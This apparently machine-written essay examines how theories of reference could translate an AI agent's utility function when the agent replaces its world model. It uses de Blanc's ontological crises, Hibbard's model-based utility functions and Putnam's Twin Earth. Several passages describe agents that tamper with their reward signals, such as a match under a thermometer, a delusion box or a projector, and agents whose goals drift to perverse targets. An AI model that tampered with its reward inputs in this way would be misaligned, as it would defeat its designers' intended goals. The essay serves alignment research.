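# Theories of reference as rules for translating an AI's utility function between ontologies

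## Utility functions, ontologies and reference

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world, or each possible outcome, a number for how much an agent wants it. An agent here is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. Decision theory usually describes an agent by two parts: a model that predicts what will follow from each action, and a utility function that scores the predictions. For every action $a$ open to it, the agent averages the utility of the possible results, weighting each by its probability, and then takes the action with the highest average:

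$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

The $s$ in this sum runs over states, and what counts as a state depends on the model. An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and properties it uses to model the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) A chess program's ontology consists of squares and pieces, and a weather model's consists of pressures and temperatures at points on a grid.

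The formula only makes sense if $P$ and $U$ range over the same states. They still do when the agent merely learns facts, because new evidence moves probability between states without changing any state's utility. The formula stops making sense when the agent replaces the list of states, because $P$ then ranges over the new list while $U$ still ranges over the old one.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term "ontological crisis" for the situation of an agent whose goal is defined in an ontology it has replaced. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can write the utility function in terms of moving atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither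 basic nor clearly defined objects, and its new model may not represent them at all. The agent then has no way to score its predictions, even though they are more accurate.

Programmers might build an agent that faces this problem because, De Blanc argues, they can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand. They understand an ontology that they designed, but perhaps not one that an agent has learned from experience. However, an agent that can never leave its designers' ontology is not very powerful. So a capable agent with a hand-written goal will start with a model its programmers understand and later replace it. This does not require a revolution in physics. Even if the agent only finds a more efficient way to represent the same objects, a utility function that refers to the old representation will no longer match anything in the agent's model.

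### The form of a solution

Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The programmers have supplied a utility function $U$ on $O_0$, and the agent needs one on $O_1$. Constructing the new function from the old is utility translation. De Blanc does it with a translation map $\phi$, a function from new states to old ones:

$$U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad \phi: O_1 \to O_0, \qquad U \circ \phi: O_1 \to \mathbb{R}$$

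To score a new state, the agent uses $\phi$ to find the corresponding old state, then looks up that state's utility. $\phi$ maps new states to old ones because the new states need scores. A map in the other direction could miss some new states, or send two old states with different utilities to the same new state.

Often no single old state is the right counterpart, so de Blanc lets $\phi$ return a probability for each old state. The new utility is then an average:

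$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

If the temperature agent gives utility 1 to states at the target temperature and 0 to the rest, and $\phi$ sends some quantum state to "at target" with probability 0.7, that quantum state has utility 0.7.

This form covers practically every solution anyone could propose, and for that reason it settles very little. Let $V$ be any function on the new states whose values lie between the lowest old utility, $u_{\min}$, and the highest, $u_{\max}$. For each new state $s$, let $\phi$ send $s$ to the best old state with probability

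$$p = \frac{V(s) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

and otherwise to the worst. The translated utility of $s$ is $p\,u_{\max} + (1-p)\,u_{\min}$, which is exactly $V(s)$. So with a suitable $\phi$, any goal whatever on the new ontology is a "translation" of the old one, up to the scale of the numbers. An agent with instructions to keep a room warm could freeze it and be faithful to $U \circ \phi$. The whole dispute is therefore over $\phi$. De Blanc's own proposal computes it from the structure of the two models; the theories of reference offer other ways to find it.

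### Goals about sense inputs

Defining the utility function on the agent's percepts, the readings from its sensors, avoids the crisis entirely. Any model the agent adopts must predict these readings to be useful, so the set of possible sequences of readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which always tries to maximise the values arriving in a reward channel. A temperature agent designed this way would have a goal about the number on its thermometer, and it could switch from classical to quantum physics without having to redefine that goal.

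De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to make a reward signal the agent's goal. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent whose goal is the signal has a reason to tamper with its source. If the signal comes from a thermometer, and holding a match under it is easier than heating the room, the agent will use the match, and it will have made no mistake by its own utility function. De Blanc would rather put the information about the outside world into the utility function directly and accept the ontological crisis that results.

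A goal about sensor readings may sometimes be the right one, since somebody might want only a certain reading on a dial. But most goals worth giving to a machine concern what the sensors measure. Defining goals over readings also doesn't fully avoid the need for translation. De Blanc treats the set of possible sensor readings as a fixed feature of the agent's body, and he lists the replacement of sensors among the open problems. If the agent is fitted with a different kind of thermometer, a goal about the old readings has to be translated too.

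### An agent told to make diamond

Temperature is awkward to argue about, since it was never a thing one could point to. A better test case is an agent with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The attraction of diamond is that it seems to have a crisp definition with no human values hidden inside: an amount of diamond is a number of carbon atoms, each with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The four bonds matter because graphite is also pure carbon, in a different arrangement, with three neighbours to each atom. (Atoms on the surface of a crystal miss out on this definition. Nothing below depends on them.)

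Suppose the programmers know about atoms and nothing smaller. In the agent's first ontology, atoms are basic objects, each with a type, and "carbon" is one of the types. The utility function goes through a state, finds the objects of type carbon, and counts those bonded to four others. Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no object labeled "carbon".

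A chemist would readily identify a carbon atom with a nucleus of six protons together with its electrons, and a covalent bond with a sharing of electrons, and the count would go on as before. Finding such correspondences between parts of a learned model and the things a goal is about is called ontology identification. Once the agent has them, the translation is mostly routine. But the old ontology had no protons, so the chemist's answer can't come from the old utility function alone. The answer is also not quite complete, because most carbon nuclei have six neutrons but those of carbon-14 have eight. One $\phi$ counts every nucleus with six protons as carbon and another excludes carbon-14, and an ontology without neutrons could not have distinguished the two.

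### What a theory of reference claims

The diamond agent's utility function contains the term "carbon", and the agent needs to know what that term picks out. Reference is the relation between a term and the thing or kind it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) says that many sorts of representation, including names, concepts, maps and pictures, can refer to objects or properties in the world, so it is not far-fetched that a symbol in a machine's utility function could too.

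A theory of reference is an attempt to explain what makes a term refer to what it does, such as what makes "water" refer to H₂O. According to such a theory, terms have their referents because of a certain kind of fact, perhaps about the speakers, the history of the word, or the world itself. The theory becomes a rule of reference when it is used as an instruction for finding what a goal term refers to in a new model.

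A rule of reference yields a map $\phi$ that translates states of the new model into states of the old one. The rule assigns to each old term something in the new model, such as a six-proton nucleus with its electrons to "carbon atom" and a sharing of electrons to "bond". Every statement in the old vocabulary, such as "there are a thousand carbon atoms here with four carbon neighbours each", is then true or false of any given new state $s$, and $\phi(s)$ is the old state of which the same statements are true. If several old states fit, $\phi$ has to spread probability over them, and the assignment alone does not fix the proportions. If a term refers to nothing, the procedure cannot continue. The usual example is "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was given off in burning.

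Philosophers of science became interested in reference because of a similar problem. If each theory defines its own terms, a new theory may be about different things than the old one, which makes it hard to say that the new theory is an improvement. Laporte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, describes the causal theory of reference as an attempt to defend the ordinary view of scientific progress against this worry. The diamond agent needs the same kind of continuity between theories, but for its goals rather than its descriptions.

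Four families of theories of reference could supply the rule for translating a utility function between ontologies. In descriptive theories, a term refers to whatever fits, or best fits, the description that speakers associate with it. The diamond agent would keep its old description of diamond, a crystal of carbon atoms that each have four carbon neighbours, and search the new model for the closest match.

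Under the causal-historical theory of reference, a term refers to the kind of thing it was first used for, whatever speakers believe about it. An agent following this theory would need to trace "diamond" back to the stones people first applied the word to, and count as diamond whatever is the same kind of stuff.

On causal-role reference, a term refers to its realiser, which is whatever plays the causal role described by the theory containing the term. "Carbon" would refer to whatever in the new model forms the bonds and takes part in the reactions that the old chemistry ascribed to carbon.

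In the fourth family of theories, reference depends on the candidates themselves, and a property that marks a real division in the world is a better candidate than a gerrymandered one. David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this eligibility (also commonly called naturalness) and weighs it against how well an interpretation makes the speakers' theory come true.

### Causal history and causal role

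Causal-historical and causal-role reference are easy to confuse because both have "causal" in the name, but they involve different causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out, "causal" in the causal theory of reference describes how the use of a name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone points at a sample and calls it gold, others pick up the word, and a chain of use connects a speaker today to that sample. Apart from the sample having been there, what gold does is irrelevant to what the word refers to.

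A causal role consists of causal relations among the things a theory describes, and these relations need not involve a speaker. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the example of a theory that posits hormones, substances of unknown composition that certain cells secrete under certain conditions and that regulate the rates of certain chemical reactions. Nobody needs to have pointed at a sample for the term to refer. When biochemists later find that exactly one compound does all this, that compound is the hormone.

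The two rules can give the diamond agent different goals. Suppose the stones that gave rise to the word "diamond" had been colourless topaz, but the theory in the agent's first model described diamond as the hardest mineral, which burns to carbon dioxide. Only crystalline carbon fits that role. The agent should then make topaz under the historical rule and carbon crystals under the role rule.

History can still help determine a causal role, which is probably one source of the confusion. Lewis considers the view that a term keeps its original meaning even after scientists revise the theory that introduced it. On that view, a historian of physics may know more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does. Lewis compares this with the doctrine that "Moses" means the man at the start of the chain leading to our use of the name. But the historian of physics is looking for an old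 theory, which then fixes a role for something to occupy, while someone tracing the name "Moses" is looking for the man himself.

### From explanation to instruction

Philosophers built all of these theories to explain how people already use words. Speakers talk about "water" and "gold" and have opinions about what counts as either. A theory of reference does well if it accounts for those opinions and for how speakers manage to talk about the same things. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference, it is unresolved what a theory of reference should explain, and whether reference is a single natural kind or just a convenient posit.

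An agent needs a procedure that it can run on a model perhaps no human can read, and that assigns a number to every state. A theory of meaning doesn't have to settle every case. Lewis accepts that a term with two equally good candidates refers indeterminately to both, and in his paper on theoretical terms he holds that "phlogiston" names nothing. Speakers can live with these verdicts, but an agent with the goal of stockpiling phlogiston still has to choose an action.

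Philosophers have argued for decades about which of the four theories gets the meanings of words right, but it is much less clear whether such a theory can also serve as an instruction to an agent. A theory of reference can be true or false of English, but programmers choose the instruction, and they might knowingly pick a rule that is false of English because it gives them the goal they want. Whether that makes the choice a value judgment is a separate question.

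## Reference by description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the classical version of descriptive reference with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On their view, a speaker who refers to someone by name must think of that person as the one thing that fits some description, and exactly one thing must in fact fit it. Frege suggests in *Sense and Reference* that the description for "Aristotle" might be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", though different speakers may have different descriptions in mind.

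Under this strict form, if Aristotle never taught Alexander, nobody fits Frege's description, and a speaker who relies on it has been talking about no one. A description that fits many people, such as "a Greek philosopher", also fails, because it doesn't pick out one of them.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke sets out the cluster form as a list of theses, most of which he then rejects. On this view, if most of the cluster of properties that a speaker believes Aristotle to have, or a weighted majority of them, are true of exactly one thing, the name "Aristotle" refers to that thing. Otherwise it doesn't refer. Kripke compares the weighting to a vote in a corporation, where some shareholders own more stock than others, and he allows an irrelevant property to have no weight. A speaker can therefore be wrong that Aristotle taught Alexander and still be talking about Aristotle, as long as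 enough of the speaker's other beliefs about him are true.

Philosophers usually credit the cluster view to John Searle, who wrote in 1958 that nobody could be Aristotle without having at least some of the properties commonly attributed to him. Zvolenszky (2012) argues in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names* that this misreads Searle and that he took the descriptions to be presuppositions behind the use of a name rather than its meaning. Programmers can use the cluster rule even if Searle didn't hold the cluster view.

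### Searching a model for a match

Both forms began as theories about the names of people, but they work for kinds of thing too, if the search is for a type of structure instead of a person. The programmers store a specification, which is a list of clauses $d_1, \dots, d_n$ about the thing they want the agent to find. They also give each clause a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. Whenever the agent adopts a new model, it goes through the types of structure in that model and gives each candidate $x$ a score:

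$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i(x)$$

Here $d_i(x)$ is 1 if candidate $x$ satisfies clause $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If a single candidate has the highest score, and that score is at least some threshold $\theta$, the term refers to that candidate. Otherwise it refers to nothing. Strict descriptivism is the special case $\theta = 1$, as long as every clause has positive weight.

The programmers also have to decide when the agent runs this search. Suppose the goal is that the person who lives at 12 Elm Street should be healthy. If the agent applies the description afresh to every outcome it considers, it can achieve the goal by evicting the resident and moving a healthier person in. If it applies the description once, to the world as it is now, and then follows whoever it found through all the possible outcomes, it has to look after the present resident. The Stanford Encyclopedia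 describes the same option for names, where a description fixes who the name refers to in the actual world and then plays no part in what might have happened to that person. (Some descriptivists retreat to this position because of Kripke's objection that names and descriptions behave differently in talk about what might have been.)

A subtler difficulty is that the clauses contain terms of their own. Kripke requires that a theory of reference not be circular, and he objects that William Kneale's account, on which "Socrates" means the individual called "Socrates", doesn't identify that individual. Programmers can easily make the same mistake in a specification. If they identify carbon by the clause "burns to carbon dioxide", an agent that doesn't yet know what carbon is can't recognise carbon dioxide by its name. They could instead describe carbon dioxide as the gas that turns limewater cloudy,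 but the agent would then have to find limewater in the new model, as well as burning.

There seem to be two solutions. The agent could interpret all its old terms together, choosing the joint assignment that makes the most clauses true. Or the chain of descriptions could end in something the agent can already recognise, such as its sensor readings, which usually carry over when its model changes. A specification of carbon would then mention the readings that carbon tends to cause, which is close to causal-role reference.

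### Hibbard's specifications

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposes an agent that finds its goal by this kind of search. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who argued that an agent whose goals concern its own observations would use a "delusion box", a device for overwriting what it observes. The temperature agent would do much the same by holding a match under its thermometer. Hibbard instead computes utility from the agent's model of its environment, which the agent has to learn.

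The programmers can't know what the learned model will contain, so they write specifications for the agent to match to structures in the model. A specification can be text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or almost anything else. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent needs one specification for John Smith, perhaps his name, address and some photographs, and another for health. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm exists and doesn't describe it.

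The agent spends an initial period learning. From its history $h$ of actions and observations it picks the most probable program $q_0$ as its model, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. Then it matches the specification to the model and starts pursuing its real goal. Since the history doesn't fully determine what has been going on inside the model, the utility is an average over the possible histories $z$ of the model's internal states:

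$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Hibbard works through a small example in which the environment has three Boolean variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent has sensors for $s$ and $v$ but not for $r$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new value of $s$ is true if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise, except that 1% of the time this value is flipped. The agent scores 1 when it sets a certain action to the same value as the variable it does not observe, and 0 otherwise.

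The agent has to infer that a third variable exists. Its two sensors mostly repeat a seven-step sequence, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so the position in the sequence must also depend on something the agent doesn't observe. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the true rules, because they are the shortest ones that explain what it sees. If it does, its model has one unobserved variable, which matches the specification.

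The agent also has a delusion box, since one of its actions replaces both sensor readings with values of its choice. Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that the agent will not use it. Because $r$ always repeats the last value of $s$, an agent that leaves its sensors alone can score 1 at every step by copying its last reading of $s$. An agent that overwrites its readings has to guess, and the 1% disturbances make its guesses worse until it scores 0.5 on average, no better than a coin flip. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that it does observe but that takes a random value every fourth step. Using the delusion box would then lower its long-run average score from 0.875 to 0.5.

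This improves on goals about sensor readings because a false reading doesn't help Hibbard's agent, whose utility depends on the modelled variable behind the reading. Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof, and that in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe. The more important limit for reference is that the proposition assumes the specification has matched the right variable. If it had matched the wrong one, the agent would have protected its observations of that variable just as carefully.

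Hibbard acknowledges that matching can fail. "The variable that is not observed" would be ambiguous in a model with two hidden variables and would match nothing in a model with none. If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in the hope of finding a match. Hibbard separately proves, under some assumptions, that the agent will not choose to alter its utility function, but this preserves only the specification and the matching algorithm, which may pick out something different as the agent refines its model.

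He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. That seems fair for John Smith, but it is much less convincing for carbon if the designers have never heard of protons.

### An agent that can only believe in atoms

The model in Hibbard's example is a short list of variables, which an agent can check one at a time. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its inputs, and an arbitrary program may not contain such a list. A program might predict well by simulating a universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out the predictions, and it's hard to imagine a search procedure that would find the diamonds in that program. Programmers could limit the agent to programs in a format they understand, but an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic shows how this can go wrong.

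Every hypothesis AIXI-atomic can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms, roughly as a physicist of 1900 might have described it. Each simulated atom has a number for its type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Two assumptions avoid unrelated problems: the agent runs on an indestructible computer inside the universe, and it knows how events at its webcam become data. Its utility function uses the lists of bonded atoms to count diamond, as the first diamond agent did. Matching is not difficult because the programmers chose the format.

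Suppose AIXI-atomic runs in our universe and sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. It has to find some arrangement of classical atoms that would produce the same data, and the simplest one is an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic will believe in this computer and choose its actions to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe that contains it. It isn't clear what AIXI-atomic would do, but there's no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

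The trouble might seem to come from banning the correct hypothesis. But lifting the ban doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Consider an agent that can believe in quarks, and does, but has a strict specification on which carbon atoms are basic objects. No world of quarks contains anything like that, so the agent counts zero diamonds in all of them, whatever it does. Let $A$ be the set of worlds with basic atoms and let $k$ be the constant utility of every quark world. Let $p$ be the probability that the world contains quarks, which is less than 1 and which no action can affect. Then

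$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in A} P(s \mid a)\, U(s) + pk$$

The term $pk$ is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on the sum over $A$. A second agent that gives quark worlds zero probability, but keeps the relative probabilities of the other worlds, has an expected utility equal to that sum divided by $1 - p$. The two agents therefore rank actions the same way and behave identically, even though the first is nearly certain that quarks exist and the second is certain that they don't.

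For example, suppose worlds with basic atoms have a total probability of one in a billion. The agent can build a factory that would make a million tonnes of ordinary diamond in a quark world but only one kilogram in a world with basic atoms. Or it can carry out a strange plan that would make nothing in a quark world but two kilograms in a world with basic atoms. The agent will choose the strange plan because the diamond made in a quark world doesn't count towards its score. The factory's expected score is one billionth of a kilogram, and the plan's is two billionths.

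When a term refers to nothing in the agent's best model, the agent may keep acting. If something fits the description in any of its other hypotheses, those hypotheses determine everything the agent does, however improbable they are.

People don't usually apply the strict rule to the things they care about. Someone who learns that humans are made of atoms and concludes that there are no people to care about is reasoning as the diamond agent does about carbon. Most of us think this person has misunderstood the discovery.

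### Where to set the threshold

The cluster rule can forgive carbon for having parts. Suppose the specification for "carbon" has four clauses of equal weight: it is basic, its atoms can bind to four others, it forms hard clear crystals, and it burns to carbon dioxide (which the programmers have described in some non-circular way). After learning nuclear physics, the agent scores the candidates in its new model:

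| Clause, each with weight 0.25 | Six-proton nucleus with its electrons | Silicon atom | Electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is basic | no | no | yes |
| Can bind to four others | yes | yes | no |
| Forms hard clear crystals | yes | no | no |
| Burns to carbon dioxide | yes | no | no |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The nuclear version of carbon is clearly the best match, but the same facts about carbon lead to different behavior depending on the threshold. At 0.7, the agent accepts the match and goes on making diamonds. At 0.8, "carbon" refers to nothing in any world the agent thinks likely, so the agent goes back to pursuing worlds where atoms are basic.

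The weights matter just as much. Nuclear carbon fails only the clause about being basic. If that clause has weight $w$, nuclear carbon scores $1 - w$, and the agent accepts it only if $w \le 1 - \theta$. With a threshold of 0.7, raising $w$ from 0.25 to 0.4 makes the agent reject nuclear carbon, leaving the goal with nothing to refer to.

Giving every property equal weight, as Kripke says the philosopher P. F. Strawson wanted to do, makes the result depend on how the programmers divide up the description. If they split the last clause into "burns" and "leaves only a gas that turns limewater cloudy", nuclear carbon satisfies four of the five clauses and reaches the threshold of 0.8. If they split the first clause into "has no parts" and "cannot turn into another element", nuclear carbon fails both, since nuclear reactions turn carbon into other elements. It then scores 0.6 and misses even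 the threshold of 0.7.

Kripke remarks that "a theory really has to specify how this weighting goes". Zvolenszky discusses the same demand as the "principled basis" objection, which critics first raised against single-description theories and which also applies to cluster theories. Strawson proposed asking speakers which descriptions they find salient and keeping the ones they mention most often. Zvolenszky notes that defenders of the cluster view still need some basis for separating those descriptions from the rest. An agent using Strawson's method would also face the problem that how often people mention a property is poor evidence of how much they want it. A chemist describing atoms in 1900 might well have mentioned first that they are indivisible, but hardly anyone has wanted a diamond because its atoms are indivisible.

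Without a threshold, an agent that always accepts the best match will find a referent for "carbon", but also for every term that ought to fail. An agent with the goal of stockpiling phlogiston might choose carbon dioxide, which burning wood does give off, and stockpile that. Searle's requirement that a referent have at least some of the properties is hardly stricter, since even an electron has one of the four properties of carbon.

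Another idea is to use the scores as degrees, so that an atom in a diamond counts 0.75 and an atom in a silicon crystal counts 0.25. The agent would then make silicon crystals whenever three silicon atoms took less effort than one carbon atom. Silicon is far more common than carbon in the Earth's crust, so this could happen often.

The programmers could also fit the numbers to the history of science. Chemists kept talking about carbon after the discovery of the nucleus, but they gave up phlogiston. With the four equal clauses, "carbon" still refers only if the threshold is at most 0.75. If the best candidate for phlogiston scored 0.25 on a similar list, the threshold would have to be above 0.25 for "phlogiston" to fail to refer. Any threshold in that range fits both cases, so a term that scores 0.5 after the next scientific revolution might or might not refer, depending on the threshold chosen.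 More cases would narrow the range, but only if chemists had been applying a fixed threshold, which seems doubtful.

The programmers are probably the best source for the weights. Someone could have asked them in 1900 whether they would still want diamonds if carbon atoms turned out to have parts, and they would presumably have said yes, which is a reason to give "basic" a weight near zero. This only works for discoveries that somebody thinks to ask about. The agent could instead ask after making a discovery, but it would first have to find the programmers in its new model, and a strict search would fail if its specification describes them as consisting of basic carbon atoms.

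## Reference by causal history

An agent could also look for its programmers by tracing its own code back to whoever wrote it. That search doesn't depend on what the agent believes people are made of. Causal-historical reference handles every term this way, and the main argument for it is that people often successfully refer to things they are badly wrong about.

Many people have heard practically nothing about Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually proved it and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If "Gödel" referred to whoever fits the speaker's description, people who say that Gödel proved the theorem would be saying something true about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they are saying something false about Gödel, though surveys suggest that not everyone shares this intuition. Adjusting the weights in the cluster theory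 doesn't help, because these speakers have no other description to give weight to. Many speakers don't have even one description that singles out the person they are naming. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still use the name to refer to Feynman.

The argument also works for kinds. In a passage from Kripke that deRosset (2011) quotes, tigers might turn out not to be four-legged, tawny or carnivorous, because optical illusions or other errors misled everyone who reported these properties. They would still be tigers. deRosset gives a real example in his notes. Aristotle thought water was an element, but nobody concludes that he was talking about something other than water. The diamond agent's programmers made a similar mistake about carbon when they thought its atoms had no parts.

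### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagines a planet almost exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is a compound with a long formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell the two liquids apart. The inhabitants speak English and call XYZ "water".

Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam argues that the first was nevertheless talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ. So what speakers have in mind does not determine what their words refer to. Chemists also did not change the meaning of "water" when they discovered its composition.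 An English speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, although nobody would have been able to discover the mistake for about fifty years.

Suppose engineers on both planets had built agents in 1750, with identical programs and the goal of collecting as much water as possible. Under the historical rule, the Earth agent's goal is about H₂O and the Twin Earth agent's goal is about XYZ, and nobody could discover this difference by reading their code. If the agent from Earth reached Twin Earth, it would have no reason to collect anything from the oceans there. Its engineers should be pleased with this result only if they wanted H₂O in particular, rather than something to drink.

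Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, but he argues that his word "elm" still refers to elms because other people in his community can tell them apart. He calls this dependence the division of linguistic labor. Engineers who can't tell diamond from glass could therefore give an agent a goal about diamond, as long as a competent jeweller chose the samples.

### From samples to a rule

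In Putnam's account, "water" gets its referent when someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as the sample. The speaker assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call "water". If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker doesn't intend the definition to stand, and some fallback condition applies instead.

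The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this first step a dubbing (Kripke's word is "baptism"). Later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones and don't need to know who they borrowed it from. Sider, in *Kripke's theory of reference*, summarizes the theory for names as saying that a use of a name refers to an object if a chain of properly linked uses connects it to a baptism of that object. Most of the difficulty is in specifying what counts as "properly linked".

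As an instruction to an agent, the theory is that a goal term refers to whatever kind of thing caused the samples or training signals that introduced the term. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the records from the introduction of the term $T$, such as photographs with the label "diamond". Let $c_M(r_i)$ be the thing that, according to the agent's current model $M$, caused record $r_i$. The term then refers to

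$$\{\, y : y \sim_K c_M(r_i) \text{ for most } i \,\}$$

where $\sim_K$ means "is the same $K$ as", for example the same liquid or the same mineral. To score a state of the new model, the agent measures how much of this stuff the state contains and looks up the old utility of that amount.

Putnam stresses that whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question. Answering it may take any amount of research, and later research can overturn even the most certain answer. An agent using this rule should therefore be uncertain about what its goal refers to, and average over the possibilities as it does when uncertain about other facts.

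### The causes of pictures of diamonds

Under the historical rule, the diamond agent's goal is to make more of whatever caused the pictures of diamonds. This goal survives the discovery of the nucleus. In the old model, the cause of a given photograph was a stone made of basic carbon atoms, and in the new model it's a stone made of six-proton nuclei and electrons. The photograph hasn't changed, so the agent can find its cause in the new model by running the same search again. Unlike the strict description, the historical rule doesn't require carbon atoms to be basic, because the search doesn't use the programmers' beliefs about atoms.

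The rule might even work for AIXI-atomic, the agent that can only believe in classical atoms. In its model, the pictures of diamonds come from certain patterns in the memory of an enormous computer, so it would try to produce more of those patterns. The actions it expects to produce them are the ones that make diamonds in our universe. It would be quite wrong about what diamonds are, but the speakers in Kripke's examples are also wrong about the things they refer to.

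However, the agent needs a model in which it can locate causes. Finding the cause of a picture in one of AIXI's arbitrary programs is no easier than finding a match to a description. Programmers could instead restrict the agent to dynamic Bayesian networks, which consist of variables at successive times, with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The restriction excludes little, because these networks can represent any computer with a bounded memory. To find the cause of a picture, the agent would start at the variable for the webcam and follow the arrows backwards. This could still fail if the best network predicts the webcam by simulating some other program that simulates the world. The arrows would then show how that program works, and the agent would again have to find diamonds inside an arbitrary program.

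### Which kind, and which cause

A sample of diamond is also a sample of carbon, crystal, mineral and expensive things. Someone who points at it and says "diamond" has not yet chosen which of these kinds the word refers to. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem, because the speaker must name the stone *qua* (as) mineral or *qua* element.

Putnam's speaker avoids the problem by saying "this liquid", or by relying on context to make it clear that a liquid is meant. In the formula, this is the choice of $K$, and different choices give the diamond agent different goals:

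| Same what as the samples? | What the agent would count |
|---|---|
| Chemical element | Diamond, but also graphite and soot |
| Arrangement of atoms | Diamond, but also crystals of silicon |
| Element and arrangement | Diamond, from a mine or a factory |
| Geological origin | Diamond and garnets from the Earth's mantle, but nothing from a factory |

Samples labeled "not diamond" would help. A lump of graphite rules out the first row, a silicon crystal the second, and a garnet the last. But none of them rules out the kind "diamond from the Earth's mantle". If every diamond sample came from a mine, the samples don't show whether factory diamonds count, which is what an agent whose job is to make diamonds most needs to know.

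So the programmers have to describe $K$ or adopt a further principle, such as preferring the most natural kind that the samples share. Describing $K$ requires assuming much less than describing diamond does, because "the same mineral" doesn't commit anyone to basic atoms. But if the agent's next model has no category of minerals, the programmers will face the same difficulty with description as before.

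The choice of cause is just as open. The picture was caused by the diamond, but also by the light reflecting off it, the lens and the camera's sensor. Earlier causes include the person who put the diamond in front of the camera, the miners who dug it up and the heat and pressure that formed it. If the agent settles on the pattern of light, it can do its job with a projector, which is no better than holding a match under a thermometer. If it goes back too far, it may settle on the programmers' decision to photograph some diamonds, which is a cause of every picture in the set, and it might try to bring about more decisions like it.

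Using several instruments would narrow this down. If the programmers photograph each stone, weigh it and test its hardness, the light can't be the cause of all three records. The power supply could be, but the records change when glass replaces the stone, even though the power supply stays the same. The programmers could therefore tell the agent to look for the nearest common cause whose variation explains the variation in the records. This seems to pick out the stone, although "nearest" depends on how finely the model divides up the chain of events.

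A more exotic problem arises if the agent can model distant, very advanced civilisations. One of them might run many simulations of agents with exactly the same records as this agent. If the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation, the most probable cause of its pictures could be whatever that civilisation chose, and the rule would then give that civilisation control over the agent's goal.

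When several candidates remain, the agent could average over them as if one were the true referent. It would probably do better to ask the programmers, especially if the candidates would lead to different plans. But the qua problem also arises when the agent tries to identify the programmers, since a compiler and a keyboard are causes of its code as well.

### Reference in a trained network

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply Kripke's theory to neural networks. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk. SmartCredit never points at anything or intends to refer, so nothing in its history looks much like a baptism. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training can fix reference as a baptism does. On their view, SmartCredit's output is about being high risk because programmers labelled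 past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk" and scored the network on how well it matched the labels.

This leaves open what the output refers to when some labels are wrong. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output refers to the property that all the cases with that label share, it refers to being either high risk or one of A, B and C. If it refers to the property Pat meant to mark, it refers to being high risk, but its reference then depends on what Pat had in mind. Requiring only that *most* samples share a property avoids both results here. It doesn't help if Pat invents borrowers to get more data, because there is no fact about whether an invented borrower is high risk. A computer-generated picture of a diamond has the same defect, since no stone caused it.

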